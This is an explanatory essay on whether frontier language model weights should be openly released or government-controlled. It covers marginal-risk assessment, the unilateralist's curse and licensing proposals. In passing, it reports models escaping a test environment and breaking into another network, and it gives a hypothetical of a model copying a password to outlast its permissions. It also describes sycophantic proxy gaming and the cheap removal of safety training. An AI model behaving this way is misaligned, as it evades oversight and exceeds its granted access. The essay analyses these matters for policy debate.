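# Open release or government control of frontier language models: how the risks compare

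## What open release and government control mean

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text. It can write prose and computer code, answer questions and, in recent versions, carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Under open release, developers need no government permission to publish a frontier model for anyone to download. Under government control, a state decides by licence, review or order which frontier models are released, who may use them and for what. Neither regime exists in pure form. The choice between them involves both how much of a model the public can obtain and who makes the final decision about that, which people often treat as a single question.

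### Weights

Training a model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good enough. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a model open if anyone can download its weights, even if the developer withholds everything else. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on which more than 30 countries and international bodies advised. Someone with a copy of the weights can use the finished model and pay only for the hardware to run it.

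Customers of a hosted service send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers without getting access to the weights. The developer can read these exchanges, block them or close the customer's account. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which a model with public weights differs. More people can get it. They can change it more deeply, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on their own examples) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine). They can run it on their own computers, so a hospital need not send patient records to an outside company. The developer cannot take the model back or see what people do with it.

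The same freedom lets a user remove safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with making a poison, further training on examples in which the model complies can undo the refusals. Filters that check requests and answers from outside the model are even easier to remove, because whoever runs the weights can leave them off. The problem is milder for closed models, but Kapoor and colleagues point to similar trouble where developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

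The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, though one such actor can pass an altered copy to many others.

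A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, as two episodes at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025 it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that this model could not be rolled back in this way, and counts more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models, can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but copies on other machines remain.

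### From internal use to full publication

Between a secret model and a public one lie several other arrangements. Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted, cloud-based and downloadable access to fully open. A version of that scale, with vetted access as a separate step, looks like this:

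| Access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer's staff run the model | Everything, including keeping its existence secret |
| Vetted access | Approved users send requests to the developer's computers | Choose the users, monitor them, cut them off |
| Hosted service | Anyone who signs up sends requests, through an app or from their own software; some services add fine-tuning | Monitor, filter, ban accounts, replace the model |
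| Gated download | Approved users receive the weights | Choose the first recipients, but not the people to whom they pass the file |
| Published weights | Anyone can run, study and alter the model | Offer newer versions, which users may ignore |
| Full publication | Anyone can also inspect the training data and code | Offer newer versions, which users may ignore |

In a staged release, the developer moves down this scale over time, giving access to vetted users first and to everyone later, if at all. Vetting works much better for a hosted model than for a downloadable one. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot monitor this, but grants that gating still slows the model's spread.

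Most models that companies advertise as "open source" belong in the row for published weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, also asks for information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them supplies it. Even *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an enthusiastic article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, says that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. With the weights alone, a researcher can probe and alter a model but cannot trace a bias to the text that caused it, or check whether a high test score came from seeing the test in training. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (Eiras et al., 2024) graded 40 language models component by component and found that about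 half had open weights, while developers mostly withheld training data and safety tests.

Developers have moved toward both more and less open release. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. Large companies mostly kept their most powerful language models closed afterward. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. By March copies were circulating on file-sharing networks, and Kapoor and colleagues take the episode as proof that limits on who may download are hard to enforce. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 model on a number of benchmarks. That August OpenAI released open-weight language models for the first time since GPT-2.

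As of December 2026, American companies make the strongest closed models and Chinese companies make most of the strongest open ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, ahead of every other publicly available model. The leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, which performs at a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December for customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data. Open models are widely used. In August, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten busiest on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

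### From no state involvement to state ownership

A developer can choose any level of access without government involvement, and a government can get involved at any level of access. With the least involvement, the state has no rules specific to AI. The developer alone decides on release, and general law, such as the law on fraud, applies once somebody has done harm. Disclosure duties leave the decision with the developer but require it to report information such as how it trained the model or what its safety tests found. Under voluntary review, the developer also gives a public agency access to the model for testing before release, and the agency can warn against release but not forbid it. This review may not be fully voluntary if the same state is a large customer or could pass a harsher law, because refusing could then hurt the developer.

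Licensing transfers the release decision from the developer to the state. The developer needs permission, which the state can refuse, restrict to certain users or uses, or withdraw later. A binding order against a single model has the same effect without a standing permit system, and so does a compulsory review if the reviewing agency can block the release. Under state ownership, a public body trains the model or holds its weights. Government control in the full sense begins with licensing and binding orders, because weaker measures don't let a state stop a release that the developer wants.

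"Closed" and "government-controlled" are therefore different things. In CSET's definition of a closed model, the original developer controls access, and a market of closed models may have no public authority in it. Companies in such a market write the rules on acceptable use, and they can change or remove a model without warning, which Eiras and colleagues count among the main drawbacks of building on one. Earlier schemes of graded access, including Solaiman's, describe choices that a developer makes about its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal from October, would instead have regulators run the tiers, sort users by purpose (learning, exploration or frontier work) and set a ceiling on capability.

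State involvement can also be compatible with open release. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a language model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. A licensing authority could approve the publication of weaker models and refuse only the strongest.

The distinction between company control and government control affects what counts as evidence for each. If a company catches a criminal by monitoring its hosted model, the case supports hosting. It supports a state licence only if the licence is the reason the model stayed hosted. If a company abuses its control of a closed model, that is evidence against private control and may strengthen the argument for a public regulator.

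### Five risks

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to do harm. For example, a criminal might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code to exploit it.

*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, and *disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date produces misinformation, while a campaign that uses a model to write ten thousand fake eyewitness reports of ballot fraud is spreading disinformation.

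*Proxy gaming* means scoring well on a measure while failing the goal that the measure stands for. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks a model for its opinion of a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the model offers only praise. Training from human feedback rewards answers that people like, including praise. Institutions do this too. A developer can tune a model to pass a safety test that is a poor guide to its behaviour in use, and a regulator can treat the number of tests it has completed as a measure of safety.

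*Value lock-in* occurs when one set of values becomes so entrenched that it is very hard to revise. This could happen without anyone intending it if a country's schools, clinics and courts all relied on one model whose answers favour one side of the euthanasia debate, and developers trained its successors on those answers.

*Power-seeking* means acquiring more resources, access or influence than one was granted. Both AI systems and the people using them can do it. A model assigned to repair a database might copy an administrator's password to keep working after its permission expires. An official given a model for detecting tax fraud might use it against political opponents.

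### Marginal risk

All five harms are possible without any new model, so the useful quantity for a release decision is the marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it does not. Bommasani, Kapoor and others recommended this approach to open models in a December 2023 policy brief. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues built it into a six-step assessment adapted from threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked cases concerns sexual images of real people, digitally altered without their consent.

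1. *Identify the threat.* Individuals and groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram make such images of acquaintances and public figures.
2. *Describe the existing risk without open models.* Photoshop has long served the purpose, and one Telegram bot that used older techniques produced more than 100,000 images of women.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Online platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals among them.
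4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, after which people with no expertise can use it. Developers of closed models can block such requests.
5. *Ask how easily society can defend against the addition.* Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so recalling them is not feasible. Action against specially tailored versions, and against distribution of the images, is.
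6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Models already in circulation will remain open to misuse, and offenders can move to small or encrypted platforms.

They conclude that open models add considerable risk here. They reached the opposite conclusion about their other case, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for it, the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first. This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not shift the advantage to attackers. It applies to the models of early 2024 and cannot settle the question for those of 2026.

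The estimated risk of an open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that open language models could supply information useful for making a pandemic pathogen, and in effect recommended a ban on open models. They had not checked what the same person could find online. Two later studies, by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI, made that comparison and found no significant advantage for people with a language model over people with only the internet. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a companion article by Kapoor and colleagues, cites the episode as a warning to researchers who skip this comparison, the second of the group's six steps. When the group applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six of the assessments incomplete.

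A low marginal risk can also mislead, because each new open model looks nearly harmless compared with the last one. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raise expected harm by 3 per cent over the previous level, the total rises by about a third.

The method also covers only part of the debate in which people use it. Kapoor and colleagues designed it for known kinds of intentional misuse and set aside scenarios in which AI systems take power. It fits misuse and disinformation well but value lock-in poorly, because the harm of lock-in lies in what a whole society comes to depend on. It also cannot determine by itself whether to release a model, because it has no step for weighing the benefits of publication against the added risk, or for counting what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed.

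## The case for releasing model weights

Most of the case for open release rests on benefits that a marginal-risk assessment leaves out. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of that case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, who had proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Howard argued that such rules could concentrate power so heavily that they would make society less safe.

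Large companies now argue for open release too. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations then published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

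Many of these supporters stand to profit. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase their sales. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers that can run the models. Meta and Mistral develop models. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*.

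The other side also has a financial interest. The letter first appeared without the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described the three as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic did not, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having advocated a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

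### The argument in outline

Two individual supporters have given fuller reasons than the companies. Ben Brooks wrote *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) for the online magazine AI Frontiers. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, gave a speech at the United Nations that Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, a startup that takes an open-source approach. Put together, the supporters' reasoning runs as follows:

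1. AI is becoming a platform on which people, companies and public bodies depend.
2. People who hold a model's weights can inspect it, adapt it and keep it. Customers of a hosted service can do so only as far as the provider allows.
3. If a few companies or officials control all the capable models, they gain great power over everyone else, and each of them becomes a "single point of failure".
4. Published weights carry real risks, but society can manage them by punishing misuse, protecting likely targets and giving defenders the same models.
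5. Governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only on strong evidence of harm that cheaper measures cannot prevent. That evidence is missing for open models.

The conclusion of this case is that governments should let developers publish weights by default and regulate what people do with the models. BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) uses the slogan "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release" for this position.

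Someone who favours government control can accept much of this, including the worry about dependence on a few companies. The main disagreements are over whether society can manage the risks and who bears the burden of proof. Brooks places that burden on those who want restrictions. A restriction has drawbacks even if the feared harm never occurs, and Brooks thinks that licensing and liability rules fall hardest on open developers, who have no control over downloaded copies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour as a remedy, meaning legal protection for developers who meet set conditions. But publication is permanent, so waiting for good evidence of harm before restricting release may mean acting too late.

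### Inspection and adaptation

Brooks argues that people have better grounds to trust a model if outsiders can examine it. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes could use the weights to test the exact copy it will run, and that copy will stay the same until the hospital replaces it. Brooks lists faults that such tests might uncover, including backdoors in code the model writes, encouragement of self-harm and unauthorised emails to the police. Customers can also test a hosted model's answers, but the provider may change the model the following week. People with the weights can also study the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and train it further to see which hidden behaviours emerge.

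A developer could get some of these benefits without publication by giving the weights to a few trusted auditors. Howard would rather rely on the world's researchers than on a handful of people at a company, and the July signatories warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The case for publication then depends on how much a large, unselected crowd would find that good auditors would miss. Neither Howard nor the signatories quantify this. Even a crowd is limited in what it can find without the training data, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for fully open-source models for science and society.

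Adaptation is easier to observe. By August 2025, according to Brooks, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These counts show a lot of experimentation, but not how many of the adapted versions work well.

The July signatories' main example is computer security. If attackers use advanced AI, they argue, defenders need models of comparable ability to simulate attacks and respond to them. BSA adds that defenders benefit from running a model on their own computers. A bank's security team may not want to send a list of the bank's weak points to an outside company, even under a privacy contract. The original signatories included CrowdStrike, which sells cyber defence and so has both expertise and a commercial interest in this argument. Attackers can download the same models, however,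 and only evidence on actual misuse can show which side gains more.

LeCun is more concerned with language and culture. People increasingly get information through AI assistants, and he holds that no assistant can be free of bias. He thinks smaller languages and unfamiliar political traditions will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply all the assistants. He wants many different assistants for the same reason that a country needs a varied press.

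Most countries cannot build a leading model alone, so LeCun and colleagues started Project Tapestry, a plan for training one jointly. Each participant would train on its own texts, using its own computers, and send the others only the resulting weights. The group would combine these into a shared model, which each participant could fine-tune for its own public. An archive of Kazakh literature could shape the model without leaving Kazakhstan. A company could also add Kazakh to a hosted service, but Kazakh speakers would then depend on the company to keep supporting it. Tapestry held its first workshop in May 2026, with participants from India, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and elsewhere. LeCun's prediction that such an effort could surpass the proprietary models has not been tested.

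### Protection from withdrawal

In June 2026 the United States blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced closed models. LeCun compared the decision to a ban on the printing press (*LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, TechCentral.ie, 2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators complained that the Department of Commerce had turned a rarely used power against Anthropic, and warned that such unpredictable controls give customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison thought it reasonable for the July signatories to worry about limits on open models too, given what had happened to Fable.

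A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working despite an order of this kind. Both sides agree that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Amodei objects to this, while supporters see it as a strength, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Published weights protect a user from a mistaken withdrawal only because any withdrawal would fail, including a justified one.

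The protection is also narrower than it may look. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can drop a model or comply with an order to do so. Having a model's weights also gives users no right to its successors, so if the developer stops releasing weights, they keep what they have but gradually fall behind. Brooks notes that Meta, long a champion of open models, delayed the release of its largest one and suggested that it might keep future models behind a paywall.

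### Limits on power

Howard's central argument is about what would happen if AI became extremely powerful. Nobody can guarantee that people will never use a general-purpose model for harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this for a computer. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the weights from the public and allow only a narrow hosted service. The developer's staff still have the full model and can study it, fine-tune it and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Other people who want power then try to steal the weights, or seek positions in the companies and government departments that control access. Howard thinks a licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world", while the public would lack comparable tools to defend itself.

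LeCun reaches a similar conclusion from almost the opposite premise. In the United Nations speech, LeCun called the dangers of AI "very widely overstated", so strong evidence of danger would directly weaken LeCun's argument. Howard's argument could withstand such evidence, but it assumes that many well-meaning people with powerful models can contain the few who mean harm. That may be true of fraud, since banks can use AI to spot suspicious payments, but it would be false of any weapon that one person could build with a model's help and nobody else could stop in time.

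Releasing model weights would also distribute power less evenly than Howard suggests. Everyone could have the same weights, but a company with 100,000 chips could run far more copies of the model than a university with 100.

Howard also claims that only using a model can cause harm, not developing it. An incident in July 2026 counts against this. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without being instructed to. A rule that covered only finished products would not have applied. The incident doesn't favour closed weights either, since it happened inside the company that was supposed to be in control.

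### How capable a model to publish

The strong version of the case is that developers should be free to publish even the most capable models. Howard asks what would happen "if everyone got access to the full power of AI". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a post quoted by Noqta (2026) that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Brooks also wants openness at the frontier, but would allow restrictions on technology designed for unlawful use and, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release. Developers would share the findings with public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and document their reasons for releasing the model.

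The moderate version of the case is to publish models somewhat behind the frontier. Brooks, who opposes this approach, saw companies converging on it in 2025. OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the closed GPT-5, which followed two days later. BSA takes a different moderate position, opposing restrictions on open models in general but recommending narrow safeguards for frontier models that pose national security risks, in a July letter to a Senate committee (BSA, 2026). The July industry letter is compatible with either version of the case. Its signatories oppose premature restrictions but expect most organisations to run smaller, cheaper models for most work.

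Some of the arguments for release hold even if developers publish only older models. A model a few months behind the newest is good enough for a Kazakh assistant or a hospital's summaries, and it provides a fallback if a closed service disappears. Researchers can also learn much from it, though they will miss faults that arise only in newer models. Howard's argument about power depends on releasing the newest models without delay, because a delay preserves the gap between insiders and everyone else. So does the argument about cyber defence, if attackers have the newest models. These two arguments therefore support publishing the models whose misuse would be most dangerous.

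For now the moderate version roughly describes the market. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. No rule enforces this lag, and it doesn't limit how capable the models available to the public can become. A model that trails the frontier in 2026 is far stronger than the frontier models of 2023, when Howard wrote. A lag provides time to find out what a model can do and to prepare for it.

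### The comparison with open-source software

The July signatories begin their letter with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet. Howard cites the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. LeCun recalls that companies starting a website in the late 1990s had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems, and that cheap hardware and open-source software replaced these within a few years.

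This is plausible as a prediction about adoption, since businesses like tools they can change and run cheaply. But the supply of new models is less certain. A volunteer can improve Linux on a laptop, whereas training a frontier model costs a fortune, and Brooks concedes that the few firms able to pay may share their models only for a time. Widder, Whittaker and West found in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that "open" is often more marketing than description in AI.

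The comparison with open-source software is weaker on security. When a researcher finds a flaw in open-source code, the project can correct the faulty lines and publish a patch, which stops attacks that rely on the flaw on every server where it is installed. A flaw in a language model usually has no faulty line to correct, so the developer has to train the model further and publish new weights. The flaw stays in every copy already downloaded and can persist in the thousands of versions adapted from those copies. The signatories admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

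The best reply is that hosts and users can move to the newer version. Old software also stays in use, and few people consider this a reason to keep source code secret. Hedlin expects that American developers could spread new safeguards quickly through new releases. This is a good answer for many flaws. If a model writes insecure code, its users suffer and so have a strong reason to switch, and a hosting company can switch all its customers at once. Owners of adapted versions will take longer because they must repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights.

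The reply fails when the user wants the flaw. Suppose a developer learns after publication that its model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. The next version may refuse, but a person who wants the nerve agent will keep the old file. The owner of an outdated web server bears much of the risk and can end it by updating, whereas the old model endangers other people, who cannot update it. Hedlin also hopes for better methods of removing dangerous abilities before publication, which would help here.

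Old copies become less dangerous in some ways as defenders use newer models to repair their software, because an old model will then find fewer weaknesses to attack. But its instructions for making a nerve agent will work as well as they did on the day of release.

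## The case for government control of releases

People who favour government control urge caution because nobody can withdraw published weights, a fact that supporters of open release welcome. They also argue that a dangerous model can hurt people who had no say in its release, that competing developers cannot hold back for long on their own, and that only a state can bind all of them. They conclude that a public authority should be able to stop a release before it happens.

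Two papers from 2023 gave this position its present form. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worried that a model may have dangerous abilities its developer did not expect, that safeguards on a model in use may fail, and that abilities spread quickly from one developer to others. They wanted governments to set safety standards, require developers to report on their models, and enforce the standards, perhaps through licences. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. Howard was answering proposals like theirs.

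*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* applied similar reasoning to publishing model weights. Seger and colleagues granted that open release had done more good than harm for most AI so far. They expected this to change for some highly capable models in the near future and thought developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially".

### Permanent release and the people it affects

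Seger and colleagues expected some of these models to become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved. Refusing to release such a model would only delay its publication, and the public would lose the benefits it could have had in the meantime. Seger and colleagues think part of that loss is avoidable, because people can benefit from a model without having a copy. For example, a supervised laboratory could run a model that can design both drugs and poisons, and everyone could still buy the medicines. Outside researchers could study such a model through special access, but developers might favour researchers who suit their commercial interests. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access.

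This works better for a patient who needs a drug than for a hospital that wants a model nobody can withdraw.

Testing a model before release does not solve the problem that release is permanent, because people will keep changing the model afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. A regulator that tested only the original would learn little about altered copies, so it would have to try to remove the safeguards itself and test the result.

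Another premise is that open release puts people at risk who never agreed to it. A company that adopts an open model accepts some risk in return for a benefit, but the victim of an attack made with that model did not. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) accuses leading supporters of open release of undervaluing deliberate misuse and treating it as an acceptable consequence of progress. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the open-model developer Ai2, wants open models to meet the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. This is a much weaker demand than requiring permission to publish.

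BSA and other supporters of open release would rather punish the people who misuse a model. Punishment can deter a fraudster who has something to lose and whom the police can find. It does little against someone prepared to die in an attack, and no court can compensate the victims of a pandemic.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* takes this reasoning to its extreme. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to do it, there would be thousands of such people, and arresting them afterwards would not undo the destruction.

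The hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop crimes in advance, no institution can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that someone will want to cause the devastation. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

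Amodei's main candidate for something like a black ball is biology. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he worried that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop.

The hypothesis is an imperfect argument for a licensing scheme, though. If dangerous knowledge keeps getting easier to acquire, control over releases only delays the danger. Bostrom's own list of possible remedies includes surveillance of nearly everyone and far stronger global governance, and a state with those powers is close to what Howard feared.

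### Competition between developers

Most developers do not want a catastrophe, so advocates of government control also have to explain why developers would not hold back voluntarily. They usually point to competition. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, worried about intense competitive pressure, asked the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, as Willison recounts. Amodei signed, and in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks of AI more acute.

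Yet companies have held back on their own. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its chief executive, Amodei, considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that no company can wait at all. It is more plausible that a company can wait for weeks but not for the years that a serious problem might require.

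Amodei also thinks companies can improve one another's behaviour without a law. When a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that after a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages its rivals to build stronger models too.

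Developers' influence on each other is even less reliable when the danger comes from published weights. If nine developers each keep a dangerous model closed but a tenth publishes a similar one, the first nine have done little to reduce the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can release a dangerous model without being reckless. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own imperfect judgement of whether it would do good. The person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the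 details soon become widely known.

The same reasoning applies to model weights. Suppose *n* developers each have a similar dangerous model and each will publish it if they judge it safe. Each makes that mistake with probability *p*, independently of the others. One developer withholds the model with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them withhold it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore

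1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.05, each developer is right 95 per cent of the time. The chance of publication is 5 per cent with one developer, about 40 per cent with ten and about 64 per cent with twenty. To bring the chance back down to 5 per cent with twenty developers, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.25 per cent.

These figures are too high if developers tend to make the same mistakes, and they probably do, since they read the same research and use similar safety tests. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a flaw in a common test misleads everyone. If the test is sound, each developer still errs independently about 1 per cent of the time. Each developer's overall error rate is still 5 per cent, but the chance that someone publishes rises much more slowly:

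| Developers | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |

The formula also assumes that a developer publishes any model it believes to be safe. Many developers would keep the model closed so they could charge for it, which lowers the risk further. The curse still exists under these more realistic assumptions, but the 64 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

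A licensing authority can replace many release decisions with one. If ten developers have the same kind of dangerous model and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 40 per cent. An authority with the same error rate reduces that risk to 5 per cent, but only if it decides once for the whole class of models. If it judges the ten applications separately, with independent errors, the risk returns to 40 per cent. But if the authority wrongly refuses a safe and useful model, no other developer under its control can correct the mistake by publishing a similar one.

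Requiring many approvals leads to the opposite error, blocking safe models. Suppose ten agencies must all agree to a release, and each wrongly rejects a safe model 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will block about 40 per cent of safe models. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognised this reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one party can block a good project.

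"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that when each member of a group could act alone, they give weight to the group's judgement instead. They could talk until they agree, become more cautious individually, or accept a vote. If eleven reviewers are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about six times in a million. But if a flawed test misleads all eleven in 4 per cent of cases, the majority will be wrong at least that often. A government can enforce such a vote, but developers could also agree to one among themselves, so the paper's argument supports collective decisions more directly than it supports state control.

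Unlike a voluntary agreement, a state can bind a developer that refuses to join. But it can bind only developers within its reach, and Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

### How far the demands go

Supporters of control disagree about what the state should be able to stop. MAIAM would allow open weights for models meant for learning and for some intermediate ones. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could publish those models' weights. Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category. The July statement calls models without dangerous abilities a public good. It asks for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine whether openness makes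 a particular model too risky.

In June, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November plan goes further and reaches models that a company may never release. Its five principles for legislation are:

1. *Risk assessment.* Developers assess a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
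2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or testers they license, look for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders work within the company, with access like an employee's, and check its safety practices much as bank examiners check a bank.
4. *A speed limit.* A developer waits before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The law would require 60 to 90 days.
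5. *Pacing.* An agency holds back models that reach set levels of ability before their safety and security measures have caught up.

*AI*, a newsletter essay on the plan (Parekh, 2026), describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for these decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secretive. This request is somewhat persuasive coming from a company that lost foreign users of two models to a government order in June. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

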